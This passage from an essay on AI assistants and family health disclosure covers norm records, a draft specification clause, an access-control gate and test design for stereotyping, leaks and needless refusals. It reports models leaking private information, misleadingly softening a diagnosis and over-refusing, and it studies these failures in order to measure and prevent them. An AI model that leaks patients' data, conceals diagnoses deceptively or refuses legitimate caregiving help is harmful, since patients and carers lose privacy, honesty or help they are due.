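Distributional pluralism helps estimate how many people hold a view, but it is a poor way to decide for one person. If a share *p* of patients want to know, and the assistant tells a random share *p* of them, it matches a patient's wish with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Among cancer patients in mainland China, 89.6% wanted to know, so this method would match about 81% of patients' wishes, while telling everyone would match 89.6%. Among Korean Americans in Los Angeles, 47% favoured telling a patient, so the random method would match the stated view only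 50% of the time.

Later research has tried to build and measure such models. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) connects a large model to several small ones, each trained on texts from a particular community. The large model can summarise the small models' answers, follow one of them or combine their probabilities, depending on which form of pluralism the user needs. The *PRISM* dataset (Kirk et al., 2024) contains conversations with language models, and ratings of the answers, from 1,500 people in 75 countries. That averages 20 people per country, too few to establish what people in any one country expect families to do with a diagnosis. *VITAL* (Shetty et al., 2025) tested pluralistic methods on health questions and found that they did not accommodate differing health beliefs well.

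### A norm as a structured record

A developer can make a changeable default precise by storing it as a record. The record describes the information flow using the five parameters of contextual integrity, and includes where the norm came from and who can change it. The 2025 Model Spec proposed a similar record for AI agents. It lists the tools an agent may use and the most it may spend, and sets a timer after which the agent must stop until someone confirms a new record.

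The table shows a record for the brother's copy before and after the father types his wishes into the assistant.

| Field | Before anyone asks the father | After he types, "Tell your brother about the cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Father | Father |
| Sender | Daughter, through the assistant | Daughter, through the assistant |
| Recipient | Brother | Brother |
| Information type | Any serious diagnosis | Diagnosis, stage and treatment of this cancer |
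| Transmission principle | The father must agree first | The father has agreed |
| Scope | While he can decide for himself | This illness, while he can decide for himself |
| Source | Developer's default | Father's own words |
| Confidence that it matches his wishes | Low | High |
| Who may override it | Father, or a representative if he can't decide | Father, or a representative if he can't decide |
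| Limits no override can remove | No false information about his health, no silence about serious danger | No false information about his health, no silence about serious danger |
| Review | As soon as someone can ask him | When he gets new results, or changes his mind |

The father's wishes about what he hears himself belong in a separate record.

Source and confidence need separate fields because relatives' reports vary in reliability. Suppose 10.4% of patients would rather not know, and nine in ten of their daughters report this correctly. If 5% of the other patients' daughters wrongly say their fathers don't want to know, a daughter who says this is right about 68% of the time. If 30% do, she is right about 26% of the time. Researchers have not measured these error rates, so a developer should be wary of assigning a single confidence score to everything relatives say.

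Someone reading the record later may also mistake a guess for the father's wish, for example if a model filled in "family decides" because he has a Chinese name. The source field should therefore allow "unknown", and a norm inferred from a name or language should not change what the assistant discloses.

### A draft clause

A specification also needs wording that people can read. The following clause combines a changeable default with a few fixed limits:

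"Help people care for their relatives. Explain health information they already have, without demanding proof of permission, unless there is a specific sign of harm. Before you give a patient's information to someone new, or keep it from the patient, find out what the patient wants. Give most weight to the patient's own words, and treat a relative's report as evidence. Never infer the patient's wishes from their name, language or nationality. If you don't know what the patient wants, help the user ask, and don't disclose or conceal anything in the meantime. A patient who can decide may change these defaults at any time, and a representative may do so when the patient can't. No one may authorise you to tell patients something false about their health, to stay silent about a serious danger to them, or to help someone get their information by stealth or threats."

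In the Toronto case, the clause leads to the same replies as the step-by-step procedure. The assistant gives the daughter an explanation, writes a note that openly leaves out the result, withholds a copy from the brother until the father agrees, and offers to tell the father when he asks.

The outcome depends on the father's wishes. If he has approved a family-led arrangement by saying that his son should decide everything, the assistant can deal with the son until the father asks a question of his own.

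The clause's instruction, "Don't disclose or conceal anything," isn't entirely neutral, because the father still doesn't know that he has cancer while the family waits. The developer could add a deadline, such as the next appointment at which he must decide on treatment. The clause also depends on the assistant knowing who is typing. A family that believes its authority doesn't come from the patient will reject the clause.

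### Enforcing a norm outside the model

A model may read the clause correctly and still send the report. To prevent this, *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving decisions about access from the language model to ordinary software that sits between the model and a store of documents. A person or institution with authority writes the policy, and the software applies it mechanically.

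When someone asks for a document, the system first finds the identifiers of possible matches without opening them. For each match, the gate then checks the person's role, the setting where that role applies, and which patients they have an authorised relationship with. It compares these with the document's subject, its sensitivity level and the roles allowed to receive it. The gate passes the document to the model only if every check succeeds. It doesn't process the wording of the request, so persuasive wording can't change its decision.

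Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on 105 synthetic documents from a medical organisation and 24 imaginary people, such as doctors, nurses and patients. Each person requested every document, and the gate applied the written policy correctly in all 2,520 decisions. This shows that the software works, but the test did not assess whether the policy is good.

The researchers then had language models, instead of people, label the documents. The models identified the sensitivity level correctly for 78% to 86% of documents, but some reproduced the full list of permitted recipients for as few as 23%. When the models labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the access decisions changed. In a test on 214 information flows from American court cases about HIPAA, the most accurate configuration still allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

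This suggests that, for family health information, a model could fill in the information type of a structured norm, but the patient should supply the recipients and conditions. If such a gate protected the father's report, his son would get nothing until the father authorised him, even if the daughter told the assistant that all Chinese families share medical news.

However, the gate would not stop the softened translation. The daughter is allowed to read the report, so the gate would pass it to the assistant, and she could ask the assistant to rewrite it. Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that the gate controls what reaches the model but not what the model writes. The design also assumes that another system has verified each person's identity, which the family tablet doesn't do. If the father asked for his report through his daughter's account, the gate would treat him as his daughter.

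The gate also handles the transmission principle too simply for a family. It records the principle in the label but doesn't check it separately, because permitted roles and relationships stand in for it. That works for a nurse on a ward, but a condition such as "tell my son, but only after the operation" would need another field.

### The criticism of frozen norms

Somebody has to write a gate's policy, and a trained model needs examples of right and wrong answers. Thornton and colleagues report that some earlier researchers took these norms from legislation or court rulings, and others from surveys. For their own synthetic documents, they wrote the labels by hand. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that laws and survey answers are not the same as the norms of a social setting. Also, once such a norm is part of a system, the people it governs may have no way to change it.

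In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) found that four small models distinguished appropriate from inappropriate information flows in their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Yet one model, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. The researchers identified directions in the activations that corresponded to the information type, recipient and transmission principle. Adding all three while the model was answering reduced leaks to 5%.

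The method makes a model act more consistently on a norm, but the researchers decided in their templates which information flows counted as appropriate. If the templates had treated telling a son without his father's consent as a breach, the adjustment would have pushed the model towards that view in every family. The father would find it difficult to undo a norm stored as a direction in the model's activations.

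*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* suggests why developers build systems this way. It reviewed 31 research papers on protecting what users type. More than three quarters proposed a method for every use of a language model, and more than half didn't discuss their method's limitations. The 11 publicly available tools it reviewed were all for general chatbot use. The paper recommends deploying models for specific applications and testing privacy for each one. A separate mode for carers could follow that advice. It would indicate that the user is probably asking about somebody else, but not what that person wants.

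Some norms should stay fixed. Patients can rely on a ban on false diagnoses only if relatives can't negotiate it away. The criticism that a specification freezes norms applies to defaults about who is told what. Under an American default written in 1961, doctors would have concealed cancer diagnoses from patients, and by 1977 most doctors would have rejected that default. A developer who keeps defaults in records, each with a source and a review date, can correct them without retraining the model.

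### Designing a test

A developer still has to test whether the assistant follows the clause, and *matched scenarios* are useful for this. A researcher writes a request, makes a copy that differs in one detail, and compares how the assistant responds to each. The detail may be the patient's name, the language of the request, the user's role or the patient's stated wish.

| Measure | Example of the detail that changes | What the assistant should do |
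|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | The patient is Mr Chen or Mr Clark | Make the same decision |
| Compliance with the patient's wish | He wants to hear everything, or wants to be spared | Change its decision to match |
| Wrongful disclosure | The report would go to his surgeon or his former employer | Send it only to the surgeon |
| Needless refusal | A son asks about tablets his mother showed him, or tablets he found by searching her room | Help the first son without asking for permission |

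No single measure is enough, because an assistant that refuses everything would never stereotype anyone or disclose anything wrongly. One that tells every patient everything would also treat Mr Chen and Mr Clark alike, but it would ignore a patient's request not to be told. The researcher should report all four results and test the assistant on about as many requests that deserve help as requests that don't.

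The mix of scenarios affects the main results. Wang and colleagues used 100 scenarios in which sharing was appropriate and 100 in which it wasn't, and their overall score penalises both leaks and needless refusals. If leaks could occur only in the inappropriate half, a leak rate of 42.5% across all 200 means the model leaked in 85 of those 100. In the Privacy Conductor test, permitting access was correct for only 259 of the 2,520 decisions, so a gate that refused everything would have been right almost 90% of the time.

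Some details are hard to change on their own. A Chinese version of an English request may sound more deferential or urgent, so bilingual reviewers should check that the request is the same in both versions. The assistant should answer in the user's language, and the researcher should compare its decisions, not its style. A change in the user's role may justify a different answer. Treating an employer differently from a daughter isn't stereotyping, but treating sons and daughters differently probably is.

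Repeated wording can also mislead a researcher. If every request says "without the word 'cancer'", the assistant may learn to recognise that phrase but miss a similar request from a daughter who writes "make it sound like gastritis". The test should therefore include many phrasings, some of which the developer keeps out of training.

Researchers often use another AI model to judge the answers. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, generates prompts and has a language model assess whether the responses follow the developer's published specification. This is inexpensive, but the judge may share the tested model's assumptions about families. A more direct way to check the softened translation is to give it to Chinese readers of about the father's age and ask what illness the patient has. If most of them answer "gastritis", the translation is misleading, even if a judge finds no false sentence in it.

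### A worked example

Suppose a researcher writes 400 requests in which relatives ask an assistant to rewrite a medical report in plain English and leave out the diagnosis. The relatives don't mention what the patient wants. Each request has one version about Mr Chen and another about Mr Clark. The researcher counts how often the assistant leaves out the diagnosis without suggesting that the relative ask the patient.

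| | Conceals it from Mr Clark | Doesn't conceal it from Mr Clark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals it from Mr Chen | 44 | 48 | 92 |
| Doesn't conceal it from Mr Chen | 16 | 292 | 308 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The assistant conceals the diagnosis from Mr Chen in 23% of requests and from Mr Clark in 15%, a difference of 8 percentage points. Among the 400 pairs (*n*), it conceals the diagnosis only from Mr Chen in 48 (*b*) and only from Mr Clark in 16 (*c*). The standard error of the difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*, or about 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

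This calculation assumes the 400 pairs are independent, but they may not be. If the researcher wrote 40 basic stories and made ten variants of each, the variants of a story will tend to get similar answers. With a correlation of 0.2 between variants of the same story, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7. The interval then runs from about 2 to 14 points. The assistant still appears to stereotype, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

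The researcher should not count all 64 pairs with different answers as stereotyping, because a model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, as it did when Thornton and colleagues repeated their labelling. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, so the difference between 48 and 16 is better evidence of stereotyping. Running each version several times would reduce the noise.

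The developer also needs to know why the gap closes after a correction. The assistant might now ask both men's relatives what the patient wants, or it might refuse to help either family. Only the first is an improvement, and the developer can use the measure of needless refusal to tell them apart.

Detecting rare failures requires larger tests. Even if the assistant refuses all 100 test requests from husbands who admit to spying on their wives' records, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the researcher would need about 3,000 independent requests with no failures. For dangers like this, a developer should also deliberately look for weaknesses, because a husband who gets a refusal will reword his request.

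### Who should decide the right answers?

Scoring the test requires labeling each response right or wrong. Mireshghallah argues that privacy questions often have no "single 'correct' answer", because several views can be valid at once, but the test can be useful even if societies disagree on some scenarios. When the patient has clearly said what they do or don't want to hear, responses can be labeled by whether they follow that wish. The developer can also label responses that breach its fixed limits as wrong, as long as it publishes those limits as its own commitments.

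A defender of family-determination would rightly say that this builds the developer's answer into the test. The test measures whether the assistant follows the specification. It can't establish that the specification is right, so the developer can't use a good score to answer a family that rejects the specification.

People outside the company are most useful where the patient's wish is unknown. They could judge whether a proposed question is too alarming, or whether a gentle translation is still honest. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a similar, small-scale pilot in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. If they were spread evenly over 90 societies, there would be about 11 people from each.

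A panel for family health information should include patients, relatives who care for them, interpreters and clinicians, and represent several views from each society. The developer should ask each person to answer as both patient and relative, in random order. The role can matter a great deal, as it did for the nurses in Shandong who wanted to hear about their own illness but would have withheld such news from a patient. A panel of only relatives might approve an assistant that they would not want to rely on if they were ill.

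The developer should keep a record of disagreements instead of replacing them with a majority vote. If 14 of 20 patients from one society accept a response, the label could record those numbers and the six objectors' reasons. The margin of error on that 70% is about 20 points either way, so it's uncertain whether most patients in that society would accept the response. If the six object because the wording would frighten them, the developer can try different wording. If they object because the assistant would let their children read the report first, better wording won't help, and the assistant has to ask each patient what they prefer.
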